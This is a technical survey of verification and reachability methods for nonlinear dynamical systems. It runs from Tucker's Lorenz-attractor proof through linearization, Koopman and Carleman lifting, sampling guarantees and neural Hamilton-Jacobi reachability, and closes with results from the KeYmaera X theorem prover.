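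For a chaotic system, a tool can still prove where trajectories stay, even if it cannot predict where they are at a given moment. In the Lorenz system, a short calculation is enough. Let D be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). When we calculate its rate of change, the terms in xy and xyz cancel, leaving

dD/dt = −20x² − 2y² − (16/3)z(z − 38).

This is negative everywhere outside an ellipsoid that lies inside the ball of radius 40 around (0, 0, 38). Every trajectory on the ball's surface therefore moves inwards, so none that starts inside can leave. This proves, for example, that x stays between −40 and 40 forever. The bound is loose, since x stays within about 20 of zero in simulations, and it does not determine the sign of x at time 50.

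Simulations had long suggested that almost all Lorenz trajectories approach a strange attractor, an intricate set of zero volume on which neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the question of whether this attractor exists in his list of problems for the twenty-first century. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) proved that it does, and that it persists under small changes to the equations' coefficients.

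Tucker's proof avoids long forecasts by following each set for only one loop. It uses the horizontal plane z = 27, which trajectories cross repeatedly. The program started with one rectangle in this plane, with sides of 1/128, and computed an enclosure of all its trajectories until they returned to the plane. It then added every rectangle that the enclosure touched and did the same for each. Whenever a set grew too large, the program split it. The process stopped at 7,260 rectangles, whose trajectories all return to the same collection or to its mirror image. The equations are symmetric, so the mirror image needed no separate computation.

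This shows that trajectories stay near the attractor, but not that they separate. The program therefore also gave each rectangle a cone of directions and computed how a loop changes small gaps between trajectories in those directions. Tucker found, unexpectedly, that some loops shrink the gaps, in the worst case to about 12% of their length. But after an initial period, every trajectory divides into segments of at most 31 loops, and each segment expands the gaps by a factor of more than 2.79.

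Tucker had to treat trajectories that pass close to the origin separately, because they can take arbitrarily long to leave. There he stopped the program and used a change of coordinates that makes the equations almost linear, with error bounds derived largely by hand. The computations took about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

Tucker later found and fixed some bugs in the program. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, therefore repeated the computations with a solver proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. This took 132 hours of processor time, or six and a half hours on 22 parallel threads, while Tucker's original program took 30 hours of processor time on a laptop-class processor. The verification covers the loops and the growth of gaps, but it assumes Tucker's bounds near the origin and does not cover the final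 argument that these results imply the attractor exists.

Immler's work also shows how much computing time over-approximation can add. An earlier version took about 7,000 hours of processor time to enclose the attractor, without computing how gaps grow. The new version can do the same in about three hours, mostly because it splits sets less often and intersects them with fewer intermediate planes.

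Researchers still produce such proofs. *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers a trajectory that connects two resting states in the Shimizu–Morioka system, another three-variable model related to Lorenz's.

### Bounds on averages

Tucker's theorem also implies that long-run averages are the same for almost all starting points near the attractor. Goluskin (2016), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, shows how to bound these averages without computing trajectories. The method relies on the fact that if a quantity stays bounded forever, its rate of change averages to zero.

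For example, z stays bounded, so its rate of change, xy − (8/3)z, averages zero. The rate of change of x²/20, which is xy − x², also averages zero for the same reason. The averages of (8/3)z, xy and x² are therefore equal, and since x² is never negative, the average of z cannot be negative. For harder bounds, a computer searches for a suitable polynomial to use in place of z or x²/20.

Goluskin proved that the average of z is at most 27 on every Lorenz trajectory. The average is about 23.5 on chaotic trajectories, but the bound cannot be lower because the system has two unstable resting points at z = 27. For eleven other averages, Goluskin used interval arithmetic to prove upper bounds within 1% of the largest values found on any trajectory.

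Such a bound has no time horizon, but it is weaker than a safety proof, because a system can have a safe average and still occasionally enter an unsafe state. The search also becomes computationally demanding as variables are added. Parker and Goluskin use related methods to bound Lyapunov exponents, and their largest example has six variables.

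## Can nonlinear dynamics be replaced by linear ones?

Linear tools can handle many more variables, which makes replacing nonlinear equations with linear ones attractive. The replacement is sound only if the tool bounds the difference between the two models and adds that bound to the result. A tool can keep the difference small by updating the linear model as the reachable set moves, by giving each region of the state space its own model, or by adding variables until the equations become linear.

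### Linearizing around a point

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second at a small angle ψ to the road, so that its speed along the road is 10 cos ψ. The cosine is flat at ψ = 0, so the best linear approximation there is a constant 10. If ψ stays within 0.1 radians of zero, the speed along the road lies between 9.95 and 10. The tool can make the linear model cover all these speeds by adding an unknown input between −0.05 and 0. If ψ stays within 0.01 radians of zero, the error is at most 0.0005.

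Taylor's theorem shows why the error depends on the square of the set's width. For one variable,

f(x) = f(x*) + f′(x*)(x − x*) + ½f″(ξ)(x − x*)²,

where ξ is some point between x* and x. The first two terms on the right are the linear model, and the last is the error. The tool does not know ξ, but it can bound f″ over the whole set. If the set has width w, x* is its centre and |f″| never exceeds M, the error is at most Mw²/8.

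*Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2008) turned this into an algorithm that builds a new linear model at each time step. The linearization error depends on which states the system visits during the step, and those states depend on the error. The algorithm therefore starts with an allowance for how far the error may enlarge the set. It computes the linear reachable set, enlarges it by the allowance and bounds the error over the result. If that error would enlarge the set by no more than the allowance, the step is valid. Otherwise the algorithm splits the set in two and tries again.

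One test of the method used a chain of water tanks, each draining into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its water level. The starting levels and a disturbance to the inflow were uncertain, the model had no switching, and the time horizon was 400. The computation took 18 seconds for 6 tanks, 170 seconds for 18 and 704 seconds for 30, so five times as many variables took 39 times as long. Thirty is twice the number of differential equations in the largest nonlinear model of the 2026 competition, but the tanks are easier because the square root function is nearly linear over a small range, unless the tank is almost empty. The two-variable van der Pol oscillator, whose sets the program had to split, took 76 seconds, which is longer than 12 tanks took.

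The main weakness of replacing nonlinear dynamics with linear ones is splitting. Althoff writes in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* that the number of linear models grows exponentially once sets need to be split, which was a reason for moving to polynomial zonotopes.

### The traffic benchmark

The ten-variable traffic benchmark, in which a car follows a planned path despite disturbances, suits linearization well. Its equations contain a tangent, a sine and a cosine. A controller compares the car's steering angle, heading, speed and position with the plan and corrects the steering and acceleration. Tools must show that, along the whole path, the car never hits an obstacle or the edge of the road and the controller's commands never exceed the car's limits.

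The car's heading starts within 0.0004 radians of a known value and each position coordinate within 2 millimetres, and the measurement errors are equally small. Geretti and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | Time | Method, or reason for no result |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 152 s | linearization, with steps of 0.005 |
| DynIbex | 573 s | Runge-Kutta method with bounded errors |
| JuliaReach | 32 s | Taylor models, with disturbances held constant |
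| Ariadne | no result | cannot yet handle inputs that change in steps |
| KeYmaera X | no result | software bug |
| PRoTECT | no result | accepts only polynomials, so not the cosine |

Zonotopes with 200 generators were enough for CORA, without polynomial sets. At 10 metres per second, a heading uncertainty of 0.0004 radians changes the cosine term by less than a millionth of a metre per second. The disturbances widen the set, but the controller keeps steering the car back to its path, which probably also keeps the linearization error small.

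### Cutting the state space into cells

Hybridization divides the state space into cells and gives each cell its own simple dynamics, with an error bound that holds throughout the cell. For example, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) approximates x² between 0 and 1 with an error of up to 1/4. Using a separate line in each of ten equal cells reduces the maximum error to 1/400. Some versions use only constant bounds on the rate of change in each cell. Confining x² to a range of width 1/400 in every cell would then take about 800 equal cells, because the range of x² in a cell shrinks only in proportion to the cell's width.

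The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Ten cells per axis make a million cells in six dimensions and ten billion in ten. A tool can avoid most of them by building a cell only when the flowpipe reaches it. This helps most when the flowpipe is narrow, because a wide set can occupy many cells at once. In six dimensions, a set that spans two cells along each axis occupies 64.

Hybridization also adds switching, because it turns a single-mode system into a hybrid automaton with one mode per cell and a guard at every boundary. A box-shaped cell in six dimensions has 12 faces, and a reachable set can leave through several of them at different times. The tool must then intersect sets with guards and merge the results, the same operations that make small hybrid systems hard. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator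 Linearization*, name these intersections and the number of modes as the two main challenges of hybridization.

Conservative linearization avoids these guards by replacing the model for the whole set at the end of each time step. This change depends only on the clock, like the jumps in the brake benchmark. However, one linear model then has to fit the entire set.

### Adding variables

Some nonlinear systems become exactly linear when we describe them with more variables. Take

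dx/dt = μx, dy/dt = λ(y − x²),

and call the square z = x². Its rate of change is 2x · dx/dt = 2μx² = 2μz, so the system becomes

dx/dt = μx, dy/dt = λy − λz, dz/dt = 2μz.

All three equations are linear, and they involve no approximation.

The nonlinearity is now in the initial set. If y starts at 0 and x starts at any x₀ between −1 and 1, the starting points (x₀, 0, x₀²) form a parabola. With μ = λ = −1, the exact solution after one time unit is x = 0.37x₀ and y = 0.23x₀², so y is 0 whenever x is 0. If a tool encloses the parabola in a box, which includes (0, 0, 1), its result also contains the point x = 0, y = 0.23, which no trajectory reaches. A polynomial zonotope avoids this error. Either way, the tool handles the curvature only once, at the start, instead of at every step.

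The theory behind this goes back to Bernard Koopman in the early 1930s. An observable is any function of the state, such as x² or sin x. The Koopman operator turns each observable into the function that gives its value one step later. This operator is linear even when the system is not, because the later value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their later values. But it acts on infinitely many functions. A finite list of observables is enough only if the rate of change of each one is a linear combination of observables in the list, as with x, y and x², and few systems have such a list.

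### Carleman linearization

In most systems, each new variable requires another. Under dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.625x², the rate of change of x² involves x³, that of x³ involves x⁴, and so on:

d(xʲ)/dt = −0.5j xʲ + 0.625j xʲ⁺¹.

Carleman linearization, which Torsten Carleman devised in 1932, keeps the powers of x up to some order N and drops the rest. This leaves N linear equations, which are approximate because the last one lacks its xᴺ⁺¹ term.

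For n variables, the method also needs their products up to some order N. Forets and Schilling (2021), in *Reachability of weakly nonlinear systems using Carleman linearization*, give the number of lifted variables as n + n² + … + nᴺ. For 10 variables and order 4, this is 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110. The formula counts x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ separately, and removing such duplicates leaves 1,000. Linear solvers can handle either number, especially since the safety property concerns only the original ten variables. For 100 variables at the same order, the formula gives about 101 million.

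The formula applies to quadratic equations. Users can rewrite cubic and higher terms, and many functions such as sines, in quadratic form, but they have to add variables before the lifting starts.

### When the truncation error has a proven bound

Forets and Schilling use an error bound that Liu and colleagues derived for quantum algorithms. It has two conditions. The system must be dissipative, meaning that its linear part on its own decays to zero. The nonlinearity must also be weak, meaning that the ratio

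R = (size of the initial state × size of the quadratic coefficients) / (slowest decay rate of the linear part)

is less than 1. The error at time t is then at most the size of the initial state times Rᴺ(1 − e^(−at))ᴺ, where a is the slowest decay rate.

In the one-variable example, starting at x = 0.5 gives R = 0.5 × 0.625 / 0.5 = 0.625. The error is at most 0.076 at order 4 and 0.0046 at order 10, over any time horizon.

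Here, R < 1 exactly when x starts below 0.8, and the system's behaviour changes at that threshold. When x starts at 0.9, the true solution grows to infinity in finite time, but every truncated linear system decays to zero, so raising the truncation order does not fix the approximation.

Forets and Schilling's main test was an epidemic model with a population of 10 million and three variables for the susceptible, exposed and infectious groups. The model had no switching, each variable started within 100,000 people of a given value, and R was about 0.68. At order 5, which takes 363 lifted variables, the analysis with its error bound ran in 0.185 seconds, compared with 6.14 seconds for Taylor models in JuliaReach. But the bound was useful only for about four days. The formula gives a bound of roughly 45,000 people on day four, which then grows towards a million. Forets and Schilling therefore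 restarted the analysis by hand on day four, when the smaller state gave a smaller R.

Their second test was the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, on ten grid points. R was about 18.6, so the bound did not apply. The computed sets at time 0.5 were still close to the Taylor-model result, and computing them at order 3 took 0.29 seconds instead of 0.91. Without a bound, the result is an approximation, not a proof. Wu, Wang and Li (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Nonlinear Dynamics*, tested the same equation up to order 8. The error shrank when the nonlinearity was weaker and began to diverge when the nonlinearity was strong enough.

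Other bounds do not require the system to be dissipative, but they hold only for a limited time. Forets and Pouly (2017) derived one in *Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization* for any polynomial system with an equilibrium at the origin. Forets and Schilling considered this bound too conservative for their purpose because it becomes infinite in finite time, even for systems where the truncated solutions converge.

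Boreale and Collodi (2026), in *New convergence results for Carleman linearization*, prove tighter bounds. For quadratic equations, their error bound shrinks geometrically as the order rises, provided that

r · c · Θ(T) < 1.

Here r is a bound on the size of the state up to the time horizon T, and c measures the quadratic coefficients. Θ(T) equals T if the linear part neither grows nor decays, levels off if the linear part decays, and rises exponentially if the linear part grows.

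In the decaying example, r is 0.5, c is 0.625 and Θ(T) never exceeds 2, so their product stays below 0.625 and the bound holds for all time. Reversing both signs gives dx/dt = 0.5x − 0.625x², and a state that starts between 0 and 0.8 now rises towards 0.8. In this case r is 0.8 and Θ(T) = 2(e^(0.5T) − 1), so the condition fails once T reaches 1.39, even though the solution continues to rise smoothly towards 0.8.

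The tool also needs r before it can use the bound, so it must first roughly enclose the trajectories by another method. Boreale and Collodi suggest updating r at each step of a reachability computation. On a contracting system and on the van der Pol oscillator, their bounds covered longer horizons than those of Forets and Pouly.

An earlier algorithm by Boreale and Collodi bounds the error afresh at every time step instead of relying on a single long-term estimate. It combines Carleman linearization with a Krylov method, which reduces the lifted system to a small one for each state variable. In *Linearization and Model Reduction in Zonotope-Based Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear ODEs*, they report that its final sets were tighter than those of Flow* and CORA on all seven small benchmarks they tried, including the Lorenz system, though Flow* was the fastest of the three. The algorithm encloses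 the states only at chosen instants, not between them.

### Linear models fitted to data

Koopman methods can also work without the system's equations. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues simulated each test system from many starting points and recorded the values of chosen observables, mostly polynomials and their products with sines and cosines of time. They then used least squares to find the matrix that best predicts how these values change. The same procedure works on measurements from a physical machine.

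Their four systems had three to seven state variables and 70 to 131 observables. Their program first encloses the curved initial set in boxes, which it can split into smaller ones. If the boxes are not enough to prove safety, it calls dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, which is much slower.

The distance to the unsafe region strongly affected the check's running time. In a seven-variable biological model where each variable started in a range 0.02 wide, the check took 0.6 seconds when the unsafe region was far away and 179 seconds when it was close. Flow* took 261 and 239 seconds, respectively. On one version of a three-variable steam governor, Flow* was three times faster than the check.

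These times are for guarantees of different strength. Flow* encloses the solutions of the actual equations at every moment, while the Koopman program checks the fitted model only at fixed instants. Bak and colleagues measured the fitting error only by simulating from the corners and centre of each initial set. The largest relative error was below 1% for three of the systems but reached 5.76% for the Roessler system, or 0.41 in absolute terms. The Roessler test problems differed only in where the unsafe region began, and those positions spanned a range of 0.5, so an error of this size could change the verdict.

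*Reachability of Koopman linearized systems using explicit kernel approximation*, a later version by Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, replaces the hand-picked observables with cosines of randomly chosen frequencies, which improved accuracy. It also stores the curved initial sets as polynomial zonotopes, which made the method faster. Its proofs still apply only to the fitted model.

In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators with Conformal Coverage*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) add a statistical margin for the fitting error. They use one neural network to choose the observables and another to map back to the original state. Over 200 time steps, the tool then bounds nonlinear functions only twice, instead of 400 times. To set the margin, they collect new trajectories from the real system and measure how far the predictions miss. With 39 new trajectories, for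 example, the largest miss gives a margin that covers a further trajectory with a probability of at least 97.5%.

This worked on a simulated swimming robot with 28 state variables. However, the guarantee allows some trajectories to leave the computed set, and it assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (Ding and Deka, 2025) also gives a probabilistic guarantee, for the times at which trajectories reach a target set.

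In *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that covers every trajectory of the real system. They use a constant L that limits how fast the dynamics can change from one state to another, and a distance δ such that every reachable combination of state and input lies within δ of a data point. The behaviour at any point then differs from that at the nearest data point by at most Lδ. But they estimate both L and δ from the data, so the guarantee fails if the data miss a region where the system behaves differently. The algorithm also adds a margin of only Lδ/2 in each direction, half of the Lδ bound.

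The tests used systems with two or three state variables. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of states and inputs, as the number of cells does in hybridization. If each quantity ranges from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.1, a system with six states and inputs in total needs at least 15,625 data points, and one with ten needs almost 10 million.

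## What do the methods that reach higher nonlinear dimensions give up?

The largest nonlinear model discussed so far, the gene network, had 48 variables. *PIRK* (Devonport, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) reports reachable sets for a nonlinear traffic model with four billion. The tool, the Parallel Interval Reachability Kernel, stores every set as an axis-aligned box and finds the box by ordinary simulation. Other methods reach high dimensions by checking only a sample of trajectories, or by training a neural network to approximate the answer. All of these methods give up some tightness, some certainty or both.

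### Boxes from two trajectories

PIRK's fastest method, growth bounds, describes a box by its centre and its half-widths. The centre follows an ordinary simulated trajectory. The half-widths r follow a second equation,

dr/dt = Cr + q,

where q is the half-width of the range of unknown constant inputs. The matrix C bounds how strongly the variables affect one another. Its off-diagonal entry Cᵢⱼ must be at least the largest absolute value of ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, where fᵢ is the rate of change of xᵢ. The diagonal entries keep their signs, so a variable that settles down on its own still narrows the box.

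Mixed monotonicity instead follows the lower and upper corners of the box as two coupled trajectories. If dx/dt = −y, for example, x falls fastest when y is largest, so the lower bound on x uses the upper bound on y, and the upper bound on x uses the lower bound on y. If an increase in one variable never slows the growth of another, both corners are trajectories of the system itself and no box can be tighter. Sasaki and colleagues describe a similar method in immrax, a tool for neural-network controllers.

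These boxes can become very loose, for example in the rotating system dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x, starting from a square with half-widths of 1. The matrix C drops the minus sign, so the half-widths obey dr₁/dt = r₂ and dr₂/dt = r₁, and both grow as e^t. After one full turn, the box is about 535 times as wide as the exact reachable set, as in the worst case of the wrapping effect. Mixed monotonicity gives the same box.

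The system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x has the same matrix C, so growth bounds give the same box as before, growing as e^t. Here the states do spread that far, since the corner (1, 1) moves to (e^t, e^t).

Strong coupling between many variables also widens the box. Suppose each of 101 variables affects each of the others with strength 0.1, some positively and some negatively. Every row of C then adds up to 10, and the box widens by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in one time unit. The box widens this much even if the positive and negative effects nearly cancel in the real system.

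### What PIRK computed

The traffic model divides a one-way road into segments, with one variable for the density of cars in each. A segment depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so C is almost entirely zeros. PIRK analysed four billion segments in 44.7 minutes on a rented 96-core machine. Corner trajectories would have given a tight box, because more cars in one segment never reduce the growth of traffic in the next. The largest run used growth bounds instead because they need half the memory.

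Devonport and colleagues also analysed a swarm of 300 million quadrotors, with 3.6 billion variables, in 32 minutes. These quadrotors did not interact, so the task was a 12-variable problem repeated 300 million times. When forces kept the quadrotors apart, at least a quarter of the derivatives were nonzero, and the largest swarm analysed had 10,000 quadrotors and 120,000 variables. That analysis took only 68 seconds but used 27 gigabytes of memory. Each tenfold increase in variables multiplied the memory by 100, so four billion variables coupled this densely would need about 30 exabytes.

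Both interval methods are sound in theory if the user supplies correct bounds on the derivatives. PIRK's implementation is not sound, because it uses a standard Runge-Kutta method and doesn't bound the numerical error. Each box also bounds the reachable states at only one instant, and PIRK cannot handle general mode switches.

Devonport and colleagues report running times but no box widths. PIRK took 0.04 seconds on Laub-Loomis, compared with 4.5 seconds for Flow* in the 2018 competition, but these times don't show whether PIRK's box was tight enough to prove the system safe.

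### Guarantees from samples

PIRK's third method simulates trajectories from random starting states and draws the smallest box around their endpoints. This box can never be larger than the tightest box around the true set, and it usually misses some reachable states. For n variables, the method needs

m ≥ (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ)

samples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a new random trajectory has at most a probability ε of ending outside the box. With 7 variables, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes about 13,400 samples. For the interacting swarm, Devonport and colleagues used only 1,000. Even for the smallest version, with 1,200 variables, the formula gives no guarantee with so few.

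Testing a set that is already fixed takes far fewer samples. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show that two popular statistical methods lead to the same condition. If k of N independent samples fail, then with confidence 1 − β the true probability of failure is at most ε, provided that

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

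where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With no failures, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. To show that a set contains 99% of behaviour with confidence 0.999, a tool therefore needs N = ln 0.001 / ln 0.99, or 688 samples. If one sample fails, it needs 920. The number of variables does not appear in the condition at all.

The guarantee still allows one trajectory in a hundred to leave the set, and it doesn't limit how far that trajectory goes. A machine that runs 1,000 times a day could fail ten times a day on average without contradicting the guarantee. The confidence of 0.999 means that the test has at most a 0.1% chance of passing a worse set because the samples were unrepresentative. Bounding the failure probability at one in a billion with the same confidence takes 6.9 billion simulations without a failure.

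The 99% also refers to the distribution that produced the samples, often a uniform one over a box. If real operation is ten times as likely to start in the bad region as the samples are, the failure probability can reach 10%. In high dimensions, uniform samples miss whole regions. In a box with 40 variables, the states where every variable is in the upper half of its range make up less than a trillionth of the volume, but a common cause such as a heatwave could push them all up together.

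### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The flowpipe methods work forward in time from one initial set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states and classifies every possible starting state. It treats the system as a game between a controller that steers the system away from the unsafe region and a disturbance that pushes the system towards it.

Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop. If a disturbance, such as a slippery road, can reduce the braking by up to 1 metre per second squared, the car may need up to 12.5 metres. A car 11 metres from the wall is therefore safe without the disturbance but unsafe with it.

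Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe region, negative inside it. The value function V is the smallest distance that will occur before the time horizon if both players act as well as they can. In discrete time it obeys

V(x, k) = min(l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′, k + 1)),

where x′ is the state that follows x under the control u and the disturbance d. At the last step V equals l, and the computation moves back from there. States with V ≤ 0 are unsafe whatever the controller does. For the others, V also shows which control to use. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation.

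The classical method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per axis, a three-dimensional grid has a million points, and a six-dimensional grid has 10¹², which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. A grid for a 13-variable quadrotor would have 10²⁶ points. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes grids as accurate for systems with typically fewer than six dimensions and intractable above that. The method covers all starting states, so every dimension is uncertain. These dimension counts are therefore not comparable with that of Heat3D, which has 125,000 variables but only one unknown.

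Even a fine grid has numerical error. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) notes that grid solutions are accurate in practice but that researchers had not quantified how closely those solutions satisfy the equation.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to compute the value function V for any state and time. Training measures how far the network is from satisfying the differential equation at random points, an error called the residual, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The network equals the true value function only if the residual is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice.

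Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, recommend classical methods for low dimensions and learned ones for high dimensions, mainly because the learned ones take less manual work there. But training can fail even in low dimensions. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, tried DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down, with two state variables and one unknown constant. Although 26% of the states are safe, DeepReach's answer was so inaccurate that they could not verify any of them as safe.

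Their own method also simulates many control sequences from sampled states and trains the network on the best outcomes. After training, it recovers a guarantee by sampling. It counts a state as safe only if V exceeds a margin, which it chooses using simulated trajectories so that at least 99.9% of the states above the margin are safe. On the drone, this verified 24.6% of the state space.

For a 13-variable quadrotor avoiding a pillar for one second, the method verified 94% of the state space as safe, compared with 71% for DeepReach. Training took three hours. Training for a seven-variable model racing car took five hours because the car has stiff dynamics, a winding track and different equations at low speed. The method verified 76% of the car's state space as safe, and DeepReach verified none.

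A stricter safety level can shrink the verified set. For three cars avoiding one another, a problem with nine variables, Lin and Bansal could verify 81% of the state space at a safety level of 99.974%, but only 56% at 99.999%.

None of these tests included disturbances, although handling worst-case disturbances is a main reason to use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Worst-case disturbances are also hard to test by sampling, because each simulation needs a specific disturbance and the worst one is usually unknown.

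### Errors that volume hides

Feng, Qiu and Bansal's largest system has 40 variables, one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers". Their verified set covered 97% of the true set. The publisher affects every subscriber, but the subscribers do not affect one another, so the exact solution can be computed by splitting the system into smaller ones. The system is therefore a good test of accuracy, but weak evidence of how well the method works on 40 strongly coupled variables.

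*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the boundary of the learned set with the exact boundary for the same system, on 100 two-dimensional slices. The 2025 method had the best score by volume, but its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 slices, including nine where it found no boundary. These slices take up a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so random samples almost never land near them. The method Lee and colleagues propose works backwards one time slice at a time and concentrates its training near the boundary. It got the number of curves wrong on 27 of the two-dimensional slices, but 3% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe, compared with 0.25% for the 2025 method.

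Classifying an unsafe state as safe is worse than the reverse error, because it can cause a collision. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the network towards a function slightly below the true V. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe, but the trained network only approximates this solution. In a six-variable model of two aircraft, the network classified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach.

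The network was then used to override an aircraft's controls whenever it predicted danger. Even from starting states known to be safe, 7.8% of runs against a trained opponent ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach and 16% without an override.

Givens and colleagues also prove that if the residual is at most δ everywhere, treating every state with V ≤ δT as unsafe covers all the truly unsafe states, where T is the time horizon. For the quadrotor, they estimated δ from 200,000 random points. The estimate holds for 99% of the sampling distribution with confidence 0.999, but the theorem needs the bound at every point. They say that this is not a formal certificate. *CARe* aims for a formal error bound of this kind on a learned value function.

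Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, extend the publisher-subscriber system to 80 variables and train against adversarial disturbances. Their method avoids computing the network's gradients by comparing its values after extreme control actions. They also steer a model car using more than 16,000 sensor inputs, but these are observations of the car's surroundings, not state variables.

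| Method | Largest dimension shown | Kind of guarantee | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth bounds in PIRK, sparse coupling | 4 billion | sound in theory, but without bounds on integration error | widths not reported; boxes can grow exponentially |
| Growth bounds in PIRK, dense coupling | 120,000 | same | widths not reported |
| Sampled boxes in PIRK, dense coupling | 120,000 | none with the 1,000 samples used | never larger than the tightest box, so can miss reachable states |
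| Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | about 5 or 6 | worst case, up to grid error | close to exact on a fine grid |
| Neural, Feng and colleagues, 2025 | 40 | 99.9% of the verified set, for the sampling distribution | 97% of the true set, on a system that splits into parts |
| Neural, ConDR | 13 | residual bound on 99% of the sampling distribution, confidence 0.999 | no exact solution to compare with at 13 |
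| Neural, Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 80 | learned approximation, not a proven bound | errors possible in both directions |

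## How does deductive proof scale?

Deductive proof relies on an invariant instead of computing where trajectories go, so it needs neither loose boxes nor samples. The difficulty is finding a suitable invariant and checking the algebra.

### One proof for every Robertson reaction

KeYmaera X proves statements in differential dynamic logic, which combines logical formulas with programs and differential equations. André Platzer developed the logic from 2007 onwards. According to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), early applications included highway traffic, elevators and surgical robots.

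The central notation is [α]P, which means that P holds after every possible run of the system α. With x′ for dx/dt, the statement about the Robertson reaction is

x + y + z = s → [x′ = −αx + βyz, y′ = αx − βyz − γy², z′ = γy²] (x + y + z = s).

If the concentrations add up to s at the start, they still do after the reaction has run for any length of time.

The proof script that Geretti and colleagues print has two commands. The first turns the left-hand side into an assumption. The second applies the differential invariant rule, by which an equation that holds at the start continues to hold if both sides always change at the same rate. The right-hand side, s, is constant. The left-hand side changes at the rate

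(−αx + βyz) + (αx − βyz − γy²) + γy² = 0,

because every term cancels. This is the 0.2-second proof from the competition, and KeYmaera X expands its two commands into 326 elementary steps. It can also find the proof without a script.

The cancellation does not depend on α, β or γ, so the proof holds for all values of these parameters, including negative ones, and however stiff the system is. It also holds for all starting concentrations, because KeYmaera X proves validity, which *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) defines as truth in every state.

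### What the proof leaves open

A constant sum alone does not bound the individual concentrations. For example, with α = β = 0 and γ = −1, a reaction that starts at y = 1 and z = 0 follows y = 1/(1 − t). As t approaches 1, y goes to infinity and z to minus infinity, while their sum stays at 1.

For positive parameters, a second invariant rules this out. If all three concentrations are at least zero and one of them is exactly zero, its rate of change is βyz for x, αx for y, or γy² for z, none of which is negative. So no concentration can become negative, and since they sum to one, each always stays between 0 and 1. This proof needs a stronger rule than the first, because x decreases at times and the arguments for x and y depend on each other.

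Even together, the two invariants do not show how much z has formed by time 40, an amount the set-based tools do bound. To prove, for example, that z stays below 0.5 until time 10, KeYmaera X would need another invariant or a computed enclosure.

### Finding the invariant

The competition's theorem-proving category measures how much of this work a program can do alone. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested KeYmaera X in three modes. In automatic mode it gets only the model and the property, in hints mode it also gets known invariants, and in scripted mode it gets a problem-specific proof script. The benchmarks include design shapes, which are small models that combine loops, control decisions and differential equations in different ways, and case studies on train control and collision avoidance for aircraft and robots.

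| Benchmarks | Total | Proved automatically | Proved with hints | Proved with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design shapes | 61 | 50 | 49 | 60 |
| Nonlinear continuous models | 141 | 85 | 56 | 101 |
| Case studies | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The low figures for hints are partly due to a software change. KeYmaera X used to try full automation when a hint failed, but its new command-line interface does not. The number of nonlinear models proved with hints fell from 96 in 2025 to 56, while the number proved with full automation rose from 59 to 85.

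The three case studies that only scripts could prove involve more complex arithmetic. On the nonlinear models, even scripts failed 40 times. HHLPy, a prover whose users supply both the invariants and the proof rules, proved 103 of the same 141 models. Its developers had not found a suitable invariant for most of the other 38.

More computing time would probably not help much, because KeYmaera X's longest successful proof took 35 seconds, and the limits were 60 seconds for most problems and 300 for the case studies. The results are not broken down by number of variables, so they show how often automation succeeds but not how it scales with dimension.

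Human effort is often the larger burden. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an expert needed three days to prove one of its case studies, the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. A language model has since proved it.

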